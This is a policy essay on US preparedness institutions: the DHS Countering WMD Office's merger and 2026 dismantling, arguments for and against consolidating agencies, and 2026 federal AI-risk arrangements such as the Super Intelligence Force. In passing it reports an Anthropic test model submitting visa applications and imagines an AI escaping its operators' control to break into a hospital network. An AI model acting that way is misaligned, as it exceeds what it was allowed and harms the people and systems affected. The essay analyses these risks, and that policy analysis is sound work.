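DHS later tried a merger internally. In December 2017 it combined the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, most of its Office of Health Affairs, which ran BioWatch, and some policy staff into the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. A year later Congress established the office in law, with an assistant secretary to lead it and a mandate to plan for WMD threats and help detect them. The merger did not bring more money. DHS had requested about $441 million for the two main offices in their last year,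 and Congress gave the merged office about $402 million in 2021.

GAO had reviewed the plan in 2016 and recommended that DHS follow established good practice for mergers, such as consulting the people affected. DHS agreed and asked employees for their views, according to *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a summary by HDIAC, a Defense Department information centre. Morale was still very low. In a 2019 government survey, the office scored 37.6 on an index of employee engagement, compared with 57.1 for Customs and Border Protection, the next lowest part of DHS, and 76 for the Coast Guard. Only 124 people in the office answered, but it also ranked near the bottom of comparable federal offices in later years, at 403rd of 411 in 2020 and 430th of 432 in 2022.

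Employees and managers gave GAO two main explanations. The first was that the merged offices had different cultures. The nuclear office had worked with physicists and police and concentrated on stopping attacks, while the health office had worked with public health officials and concentrated on preparing for them. The second was turnover at the top. Sherman reported that the combined office had three acting heads between December 2018 and August 2023, when its first permanent head arrived, and that their differing visions left staff unsure of its purpose.

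The effects on the work itself were more mixed. For its 2022 report, GAO interviewed federal officials and held 12 discussion groups with police, fire and health officials from 15 areas. These local officials were generally satisfied with the equipment and training they received. The office supplied over 38,000 radiation detectors to federal agencies between 2019 and 2021. It also expanded Securing the Cities, a programme that helps local agencies find nuclear and radioactive material, from five areas to 13.

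However, the office stopped assessing gaps in the country's ability to detect nuclear material, although other federal agencies had valued these assessments. Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture* reported that the office's acting head admitted it had lost its focus on nuclear and radiological risks and promised to restore it. Leaders of the congressional homeland security committees, from both parties, had earlier questioned DHS about a newspaper investigation. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former staff and contractors and found that DHS had quietly dismantled or cut back several counterterrorism programmes, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*.

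The office also struggled to buy new radiation monitors for busy ports. These monitors scan cargo for smuggled nuclear material, but harmless goods such as ceramics and granite tiles can set them off, and each alarm requires a second inspection. The nuclear office had planned to install replacements between 2018 and 2020, and DHS then expected them to produce up to 99 percent fewer of these nuisance alarms. By early 2022 the completion date had slipped to 2024. Border officials said the new monitors were producing more nuisance alarms than the old ones, and blamed requirements to detect threats they considered improbable. The Countering WMD Office denied that this had caused the delays and pointed out that the border agency had signed the requirements. The full programme would cost an estimated $255 million to $293 million.

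Both parties to this dispute worked for the same secretary. Merging the offices that bought detectors had not brought in the people who used them, and nobody higher up had settled what the monitors needed to do. In 2018 GAO found a similar problem in defence against chemical weapons, where the Coast Guard, the border agency and the department's science directorate were each buying detectors or helping local governments without department-wide direction. In response, the office published a chemical defence strategy in 2019 and an implementation plan in 2021. By March 2024 it had carried out nine of the 13 recommendations GAO had made since 2018.

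The 2018 law had also set the office to expire in December 2023 unless Congress acted. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) described hundreds of employees facing job losses and an "emotionally fraught" staff meeting. Supporters in the House argued for an extension, citing the office's work with cities and at ports (Congressional Record, 2023). Stopgap spending legislation pushed the date back, but Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale* reported that the office's legal authority had lapsed that December and that about a tenth of its staff left within six months. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, a commentary critical of the Trump administration, blamed Senator Rand Paul's procedural manoeuvres for the failure to renew it.

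In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* to extend the office's authorisation. Congress instead passed a DHS spending law, which took effect on 30 April, allowing what the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) calls the "complete dismantling" of the office. The explanation accompanying the law, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divided about $375 million of the office's work among seven parts of DHS.

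| Part of DHS | Work received | Money for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Training and exercises, Securing the Cities, biological support, operational staff | $216.7 million |
| Secretary's office | Risk assessment, detection planning, monitoring of disease reports | $57.2 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research on detectors and forensics | $54.4 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors and handheld detectors | $42.1 million |
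| Airport screening agency, Coast Guard, Secret Service | Portable detectors | $4.6 million |

FEMA's share includes $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program", which is probably BioWatch, since the sum is close to its earlier budget.

The explanation accompanying the law directed the secretary to appoint a senior civil servant to coordinate this work, and to brief Congress within 90 days on how DHS would avoid its "degradation". After eight years, DHS again had a coordinator with no command authority. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a chemical security blog, thought some transfers made sense, such as giving the port monitors to the agency that uses them, but expected a coordinator to have much less influence than an assistant secretary. Coyle also noted that the U.S. Code still provided for the assistant secretary in May 2026 and that Congress needed to rewrite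 it.

### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

FEMA has gained work from the WMD office while its position has become less secure. It remains part of DHS, and the House Appropriations Committee (2026) again included disaster money ($28.4 billion) in the department's next spending bill. But in 2025 the administration held back that year's preparedness grants until the last week of September, and states still could not fully use the money nearly four months later. The explanation of the 2026 law called this a breach of trust that "puts American lives at risk".

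Congress responded with financial penalties. FEMA loses $100,000 from its operating budget for each day it is late in opening grant applications, and it must warn Congress ten days before pausing a grant or training. The secretary's office loses $100,000 for each day that more than 500 requests for disaster reimbursement have been in "final review" for over 60 days. Lawmakers evidently thought that officials above FEMA caused some of the delay, which is close to Davis's 2006 complaint.

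Being in a large department has also tied FEMA's budget to disputes about immigration. fedbudgetguy (2026), in the budget newsletter *Homeland Security Appropriations*, described how a disagreement between the parties over limits on immigration officers' arrest tactics contributed to a DHS shutdown that lasted until 30 April. Congress ended the shutdown by passing the department's budget without the disputed immigration money. An independent FEMA probably would not have lost its funding in this dispute, though it could have in another.

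### The case for the merger

Defenders of DHS argue that it needed time and that Congress made its job harder. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, contended in *Stopping the Chaos* that the department became more unified over its first seven years, while the number of congressional committees and subcommittees overseeing it grew from 86 to 108. Congress had merged the agencies but not the committees that supervised them. The Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site, explained that these committees would not give up their power, so Congress had not passed a law reauthorising DHS in the 15 years since its creation.

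*Turf Wars* (O'Hara, 2019) records that the 9/11 Commission had asked Congress to create "a single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security". Instead, the number of committees and subcommittees overseeing DHS rose from 88 in 2004 to 92 a few years later, plus 27 other congressional groups, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014). A statement submitted to the House Rules Committee (2014) put the total above 100 and complained of "a decade of jurisdictional turf battles". Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security*, written about twenty years after the merger, still counted more than 90, despite agreements between committees in 2017 and 2021 to coordinate. The totals differ because people count differently. The Atlantic Council (2020), a foreign policy think tank, urged Congress to consolidate authority over DHS in one committee in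 each chamber.

Scattered congressional oversight burdens DHS. In 2009 the department spent the equivalent of 66 years of one person's work answering congressional inquiries, and committees with different priorities can send it contradictory instructions. But scattered oversight does not explain why FEMA had so many vacancies before Katrina, or why DHS never decided what BioWatch should be able to detect. If Congress has refused for two decades to reorganise itself, anyone proposing another merged department should assume that it will refuse again.

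The argument about time fits FEMA better than the rest of DHS. FEMA was still part of the department when Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, and its response drew far less criticism than its response to Katrina had. But GAO found in 2021 that employee engagement across DHS was below the government average every year from 2010 to 2019. The Countering WMD Office was still near the bottom of the rankings five years after it began.

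Nobody can observe how these agencies would have performed if Congress had left them apart. The closest comparison is FEMA's own history, which does not favour either arrangement. As an independent agency, FEMA performed badly in 1992 and well later in the decade. Inside DHS, it performed badly in 2005 and better in 2012. Leadership and experienced staff changed along with the results each time, and the 2006 law also changed FEMA's legal position, so its place in government explains little on its own. The storms also differed, and New Orleans was an unusually hard case because much of it lies below sea level.

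The evidence is firmer on the harm a merger does in its first years. The Countering WMD Office scored almost 20 points below every other part of DHS in 2019. Since they all had the same secretary and congressional committees, the difference probably came from something particular to the office, most likely the merger or the series of temporary leaders that followed. The office also dropped an assessment that its partners had relied on. FEMA was losing experienced staff in the years around its move to DHS and had not recovered when Hurricane Katrina hit. A government that merges agencies because it fears an emergency is near may well be less prepared if the emergency comes within those first few years.

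## Is one body better than several?

The harm a merger does in its first years might be worth accepting if the merged body then did the job better than its parts had. Scholars of government have long disputed whether it would. Biber (2012), a law professor, thought there would always be questions about how far to combine decisions or split them up. American law mostly splits them. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, an article on policymaking between agencies, cites a count in which the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. *Legislative Organization* (2011) lists eight cabinet departments that together ran eighty programmes for transporting people, and notes that Congress has long known about such duplication and keeps adding to it.

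### The case for one body

Several agencies can each do their own job properly and still leave a danger uncovered. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of American financial regulation, which was divided by sector among five federal agencies. Critics pointed out that some financial companies outside banking escaped regulation, and that the system failed to deal with the risks of new conglomerates. Preparedness could have similar gaps. If an AI model helped someone design a pathogen, health officials might treat it as a technology problem and technology officials might treat it as a disease problem. A single body with a broad mandate would be responsible for both parts of the problem.

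One body can also write one plan. Lederman, in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, wrote that the attacks of September 2001 showed that the intelligence agencies had "no one in charge" and that the executive branch had no effective way to plan counterterrorism operations. The 9/11 Commission therefore recommended a Director of National Intelligence with enough authority to make the agencies work together. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, criticised the reorganisation that followed, but accepted that future attacks might involve more of society than a natural disaster does and that the country had few institutions able to cope. A single body can base its plan on what the emergency requires, whereas several agencies negotiating a plan are likely to write down what each is already willing to do.

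A single body should also make decisions faster. Building a power line across federal land may require the consent of many regulators and land managers, any one of whom can block it. Such delays are inconvenient for a power company, but they would be dangerous if officials had only a few hours to isolate a hospital network from an attack. The head of a single body could still hesitate, but no colleague of equal rank could veto the decision.

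Finally, a single body makes it clear whom to blame. Freeman and Rossi explain that dividing responsibility suits members of Congress, who can take credit for decisions that help their constituents and blame agencies they do not oversee when things go wrong. Agencies can also avoid responsibility. Jason Marisam, a legal scholar they cite, argued that when Congress gives two agencies the same duty, the most common result is that an agency abdicates it. A single named official would find it harder to do this. The advantage is smaller when dozens of congressional committees share oversight, as they do with DHS.

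These are good arguments, but governments also centralise after a disaster for other reasons. *Unintelligent Design*, a National Interest article critical of the new intelligence director's office, observed that the office had been proposed years before the 2001 attacks, so the proposal could not have been a response to what investigators learned about the plot. The proposal was already available, and it gave Congress a visible action to show the public.

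### The case against one body

If a single body fails, no other body is there to do its work. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument in 1969, in an article that Freeman and Rossi cite as a defence of redundancy in public administration. Landau thought overlapping agencies could make a government more reliable, just as spare parts can keep a machine running when one part breaks. Jonathan Bendor's *Redundancy in Public Transit* set out to test this idea in city transport against the conventional view that duplication is simply waste. Defenders of duplication claimed that it made existing programmes more reliable and the design of new ones more inventive.

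The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake later gave the claim about reliability some support. It closed the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, but drivers used other bridges and many commuters switched to the rail tunnel under the bay. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* credits the region's overlapping routes, including a tunnel with "huge and underused capacity". Before the earthquake, someone looking for savings could reasonably have called that capacity wasteful.

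Agencies can also back each other up in this way. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling regulator that enforces its safety rules too laxly, and a Coast Guard inspector who finds the problem on the same rig. This only works if the Coast Guard still has time to inspect rigs. Cuellar wrote in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that new missions and shifting budgets constrained the Coast Guard's regulatory work after it joined DHS. Legislators from both parties had expected this and tried unsuccessfully to keep the Coast Guard out of DHS to protect its environmental and safety duties.

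In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) suspected that the neglect was partly deliberate. President George W. Bush at first opposed creating the Department of Homeland Security. In their account, he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight with Congress, and partly because a very large department would let him give agencies new security duties without matching funds, drawing resources away from their older work. They saw similar attempts to gain control in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Carter's Energy Department, where the reorganisation included functions that had little to do with its stated purpose. A President's motives are hard to prove, but the Coast Guard would have had less time for its other duties whatever Bush intended.

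Even without a merger, an agency can focus on one threat and neglect its other work. A former intelligence official, writing in Responsible Statecraft (2021), recalled a manager whose branch had mostly switched to terrorism from an unrelated subject. People "began tripping over each other", and many other subjects received less coverage. In a single body, though, one leader's priorities reach every office at once. For example, an authority that Congress created out of fear of AI might let its vaccine stocks run down, and nobody outside it would be responsible for keeping them full.

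A single agency may also be easier to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to oversee. An industry needs more lobbyists to win over three agencies than to win over one. O'Connell (2006), one of the scholars Freeman and Rossi cite for this point, also warned in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* that unifying agencies could end up "destroying needed safeguards and eliminating beneficial agency or committee competition". Having several regulators is not complete protection, because a company may look for the most lenient one. But frontier AI developers are few, rich and better informed than the government, and a single agency that depended on them for staff and information would be an obvious target.

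A President can capture an agency too. Congress sometimes divides authority among several agencies because that makes it harder for the White House to control. If one body does all the government's assessments of AI danger, a President who finds them inconvenient needs to replace only one official.

The remaining drawback of a single body is the loss of independent judgement. Richard Posner, a federal judge, criticised the 9/11 Commission's plan to centralise intelligence and argued for diversity and competition among the agencies. The American assessment of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 partly supports his view. Most of the intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's small intelligence bureau disagreed, and the Energy Department's specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the argument were for enriching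 uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found no active programme. The dissent did not stop the war, but it made a second opinion available to the President. That would have been much less likely if the State Department's analysts had worked for the CIA.

The same assessment also exposes a weakness in Posner's argument, because having many agencies did not help when they all depended on the same bad source. The agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had biological weapons. They had relied heavily on one informant, an Iraqi defector in Germany who had invented his story.

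### A worked example

Simple arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. The numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured how often agencies detect threats of this kind.

Suppose that three agencies watch for the same danger and each detects 70 percent of real threats. If a miss by one does not affect the others' chances of missing, all three will miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, of threats. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a lying informant, makes all three miss the same 10 percent of threats. If they also miss 2.7 percent of the rest, they miss about 12.4 percent in total, which is worse than a single body that misses only 10 percent.

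With these figures, the three agencies miss fewer threats than the single body as long as the shared cause operates less than about 7.5 percent of the time. The comparison also favors the single body, because it rests on the assumption that pooling everyone's staff and information would raise detection from 70 percent to 90. If the merged body were no better than one of the agencies it replaced, it would miss 30 percent of threats, and the three agencies would miss far fewer even with their shared weakness.

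Having more agencies watch for threats also produces more false alarms. If each of three agencies wrongly reports a threat in 5 percent of the cases where there is none, at least one will do so in about 14.3 percent of those cases (1 − 0.95³). BioWatch's false alarms strained local officials, and a government that gets too many will start to ignore them. The government could wait until at least two agencies report a threat, which would cut false alarms to about 0.7 percent, but it would then miss 21.6 percent of real threats even if the agencies' misses had no shared cause.

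| Arrangement | Real threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of the agencies alone | 30% | 5% |
| Three independent agencies; any one can raise the alarm | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Three independent agencies; two must agree | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Three agencies with a shared blind spot; any one can raise the alarm | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| One better body | 10% | 5% |

The table assumes that the agencies' shared blind spot makes them miss real threats but doesn't change how many false alarms they raise. It also assumes that the better body raises false alarms as often as a single agency does.

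For AI, the most likely source of a shared blind spot is reliance on the companies' own information. Three agencies that use the same developer's test results are closer to one agency than to three, even if they are formally separate. To be independent, each would need some evidence of its own, such as its own tests of the model, reports from employees, or intelligence on how foreign governments use it.

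Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, gave other reasons to doubt that more watchers mean more safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), published after experts had urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites, he argued that extra guards could backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards together; each new guard, for example, might be a terrorist's accomplice. The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a computer simulation, which supported common-mode error and shirking but not overcompensation.

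Shirking would weaken detection by the three agencies in the example about as much as the shared cause did. If each agency watched less carefully because two others were also watching, and its detection rate fell from 70 percent to 50 percent, the three together would miss 12.5 percent of threats.

The strength of these effects is an open question. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) showed that the conclusion can change completely with the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection is highest with two guards, at about 84 percent, and falls to zero with six. Bunn considered this implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. If each new guard instead made the others 5 percent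 less effective than they had been, total protection would rise to nearly 100 percent and stay there for any realistic number of guards.

Bunn also pointed out that extra guards might improve each other's work. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay if the force were bigger. A bigger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task, so that one traitor cannot cause a catastrophe alone. Theory could not settle which effects were stronger, so Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

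A government could test its warning agencies in a similar way, by planting the same signs of a threat where several agencies ought to notice them and recording which agencies missed which signs. If the agencies kept missing the same signs, they would be less independent than they seemed, and the money for the extra agencies might be better spent on new sources of information.

### One commander, several sources of warning

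The arguments for one body and for several apply to different functions. Command benefits most from a single body, because contradictory orders make a response worse. A common plan also needs one body in charge of it, since the police, hospitals and the army have to know in advance who will do what. Warning, evaluation and criticism are better done by several bodies, provided that the people doing them have different evidence and do not answer to the official they may need to contradict. Disagreement between their assessments can be useful, because it shows decision-makers that the evidence is uncertain.

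*NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) makes a more general argument for assigning authority function by function. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, also by Camacho and Glicksman, distinguishes whether agencies' duties overlap from whether the agencies coordinate, two choices that reformers often confuse. Agencies may need to coordinate closely even if their duties are entirely separate, and two agencies with the same duty may be more useful if they work apart. Merging agencies because they are uncoordinated therefore risks removing a useful overlap.

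American workplace safety regulation is already divided this way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets standards and inspects employers, while a separate commission hears cases against employers accused of breaking them. Freeman and Rossi, who generally favour more coordination, think the challenge here is to keep the two apart. The same reasoning applies to evaluation before and after an emergency, because a commander's own staff will find it hard to report that the commander's plan does not work. The National Security Agency's role in evaluating AI models raises a related difficulty, since an intelligence agency may want to use the capabilities it is judging.

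One objection is that this division recreates the coordination problem, because somebody still has to collect the warnings, compare them and decide which to believe. Before September 2001, the United States had many agencies watching for terrorists, but they failed to put together what they knew, and adding more agencies would not have fixed that.

A merger would not remove the problem either. Freeman and Rossi argue that consolidation often turns a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one. Even after Congress created DHS, drug and immigration agents continued to argue over jurisdiction, and GAO warned that this could endanger officers. The new Director of National Intelligence also had to coordinate with the Defense Department's intelligence units.

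Dividing the functions also reduces the need for agreement. Agencies that must act together have to agree on many things, including money, timing and who is in charge, but agencies that only warn do not have to agree with each other at all. They need a right to report directly to the commander and some assurance that the commander will take notice.

Congress has several ways to provide that assurance. The weakest, used in the federal pesticide law, provides only that an agency "may consult" others. The strongest bars an agency from acting without another's consent, which would bring back the vetoes that make shared command slow. Freeman and Rossi place a duty to respond publicly between the two. For preparedness, Congress could require a commander who overruled a warning to record the reasons in writing, and could read them later if secrecy ruled out publication. This would not delay an order,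 so it would suit an emergency better than requiring consent.

The commander could also treat warnings differently according to how much harm acting on a false one would do. One agency's alarm might be enough to call in staff or ask a company for its records, since a mistake would do little harm. Shutting down a service that millions of people use might normally require a second agency's agreement, with an exception if waiting would be disastrous. This would keep much of the sensitivity of having three agencies watch separately, without treating every false alarm as an emergency.

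The objection remains strong on one point, that sharing information tends to erode independence. Agencies have to share what they know, or the failure of 2001 could happen again. But analysts who read each other's conclusions begin to agree, sometimes only because the others sound confident. Each agency could record its own judgement before seeing the others', which would help with deliberate assessments but would be difficult in a crisis lasting a few hours.

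Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warned that when Congress orders agencies to coordinate, it may blur accountability within the executive branch and insulate the agencies from the President. A statute establishing this arrangement would therefore need to make the commander answerable for each decision and the warning agencies answerable only for the quality of their assessments. Even then, if the President could appoint and dismiss the heads of all the agencies, they might all give the same answer.

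## Who is responsible for catastrophic AI risk in the United States now?

No single federal official is responsible for catastrophic AI risk. As of December 2026, at least ten departments and agencies each have some part of the work, mostly under an executive order and a memorandum that President Trump signed in June. The order is mainly about hacking, and the memorandum is mainly about the government's own use of AI. In October he added a temporary task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), which is supposed to recommend what the federal role should be.

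### The June executive order

Mythos, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities, did much to shape the order. Anthropic, a leading developer, announced the model in the spring of 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Treasury had done very little on AI policy until then. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined the talks with Anthropic and reportedly pushed for a voluntary scheme.

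*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), numbered 14409 and dated 2 June, creates a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose ability to attack computer systems passes a certain threshold. Three agencies develop the tests together: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian government networks. The NSA director then decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials.

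A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they might be banks or power companies that need to repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

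All of this is voluntary. Designation imposes no duty on the developer, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory approval. A company could give the government two days with a model, or no access at all, without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The tests are also classified, and the law firm Linklaters warned its clients in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* that developers may therefore not know exactly what would lead to a model being designated.

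The order's narrow subject is a bigger limitation for catastrophic risk. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order does not mention the health department or FEMA.

Treasury's other job is to run a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models can find flaws much faster than people can fix them, and several teams may find the same one. Under the order, Treasury works with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators to divide up the search, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes to release first. The deadline for forming the clearinghouse was 2 July. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in 2027, and that collecting sensitive details about models and flaws in federal systems would create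 an attractive target for hackers.

CISA has the largest practical workload. It issues binding instructions to civilian agencies on defending their networks, and the order makes it responsible for helping states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Yet it had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon, and was on its third acting director. Horizon was recruiting experts for government posts when it published these figures, so it had an interest in highlighting shortages. Even so, with a third fewer people, CISA will struggle to help thousands of small hospitals and utilities, most of which have few security specialists.

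### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. Its main purpose is to get them using advanced AI quickly. It also assigns several tasks relevant to preparedness, most of them due within 120 days (by 3 October).

The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI. The Defense Department, the intelligence director and the NSA write a joint strategy for managing AI risks within national security agencies. With the Energy Department, they also offer willing companies help protecting their models, which can include vetting staff and running joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The White House budget and science offices lead a plan for more computing power,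 including a range for testing AI in national security work. The federal personnel office is to start building a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on, which is the closest of these tasks to preparedness in the ordinary sense.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from the degraded performance of an AI system, or the loss or leak of its data. The phrase does not appear in the memorandum's tasks, although a classified annex may use it. The definition is also a poor fit for the emergencies that worry people most. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and broke into a hospital's network, its performance would not necessarily be degraded.

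### The NSA or a civilian evaluator?

Until June, the government's main evaluator of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department office that CNAS wanted as the lead agency for AI risks. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of dangerous capabilities in biology as well as hacking. Under the order, its parent agency is only one of the agencies that the others consult. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, and it rescinded a 2024 memorandum that had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main contact for testing companies' models.

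Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in the industry objected publicly and argued that evaluation should stay with a civilian agency. They have a practical reason to prefer CAISI, which they already know and which cannot compel them to do anything. But the argument does not depend on their motives. A company may be more open with an office that does not spy than with the NSA, whose director also leads Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. Outside researchers also cannot check a secret test, so an error in it could go unnoticed for a long time.

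The choice of the NSA is easy to defend for hacking. Few other parts of government have as many skilled hackers, and its staff can compare a model's abilities with what foreign attackers already do. Keeping the tests secret also helps, because a developer cannot train a model to pass a test it has never seen. But the NSA has no comparable strength in biology or chemistry.

The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have secure facilities and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, suggested in mid-2025 that Energy, Defense or the intelligence agencies could do such evaluations. Neither June document assigns them this work, so testing for biological danger still depends mainly on CAISI's voluntary agreements. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major models before and after release,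 but the Congressional Research Service noted that they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

The NSA's AI centre already works with CAISI on evaluations, so the two may divide the tests. That would be better than closing either one, as long as they don't both rely on the same company documents.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on social media on 4 October 2026. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) quotes its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI. The name comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Also on 29 September, the President and six technology executives signed the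 White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge.

Politico and the Wall Street Journal obtained the charter, which contains more about preparedness than the announcement did. According to Politico's account, relayed by the Croatian broadcaster N1 in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the SIF is to identify ways to make government and business better prepared for threats to the country. The charter covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and singles out biological threats and the water supply. The June order left out biological risks.

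Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the SIF and has become the administration's AI czar. He has three vice chairs: Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Defense Department; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Other members come from agencies including the NSA and the health department. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, the previous AI czar, are outside advisers.

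Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). All four leaders also run large agencies or offices, the same arrangement that the Graham-Talent commission criticised for WMD.

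The SIF held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to report to the President and Wiles, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The SIF itself also expires after 120 days, unless Wiles extends it or transfers its functions to another agency. Without an extension, it would have no time to carry out anything it recommends.

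The report will cover AI risks, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The SIF has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to do part of this work by studying risks to infrastructure, biological risks, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. Sacks co-chairs the council, and in June its members included Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for advanced AI. The council has the expertise, but it also has a stake in whether the industry is judged to need more supervision.

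### What the SIF can order

The SIF as a body has no known power to give orders to a company or an agency. The announcement did not specify any authority, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* observed that nothing the White House had published by early October gave the SIF a role in enforcing the accord. Its legal origin is also unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that the September order directed the SIF's formation, but other accounts describe that order only as a change of terminology.

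The SIF's leaders have nevertheless spoken to companies as though it had enforcement powers. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a "failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies have some reason to heed the warning because individual SIF members have powers of their own. The FTC can investigate and sue companies, and the Defense Department can withhold contracts. But the charter reportedly directs the SIF to consider whether Congress should require such notification, which suggests that existing federal law generally does not. The SIF did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

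Kupor has said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims. He told CNBC that officials were not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested having outside auditors report to company boards, with officials able to check compliance, and pointed to existing product liability law. Liability mostly works after someone has been hurt, so it is a weak substitute for preparedness.

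Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the SIF lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the force would lead to concrete protections or just be a public relations exercise. The White House had not told several influential Republican senators about the plan beforehand, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*.

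Trahan's point about durability is weaker than it sounds, because the WMD coordinator's post and the pandemic office both stood empty even though Congress had authorised them. The point is stronger when applied to powers, since only Congress can give a federal body a new right to inspect AI companies or demand reports from them.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Attorney General Todd Blanche appointed two deputies to lead it, and the FBI and the department's main divisions send representatives. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which offences to prioritise, and is the department's contact point for the SIF.

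If the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it when they open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* found no separate approval requirement but warned that notification tends to slow investigations. According to ExecutiveGov, prosecutors can skip notification if the public is in imminent danger or they might lose evidence.

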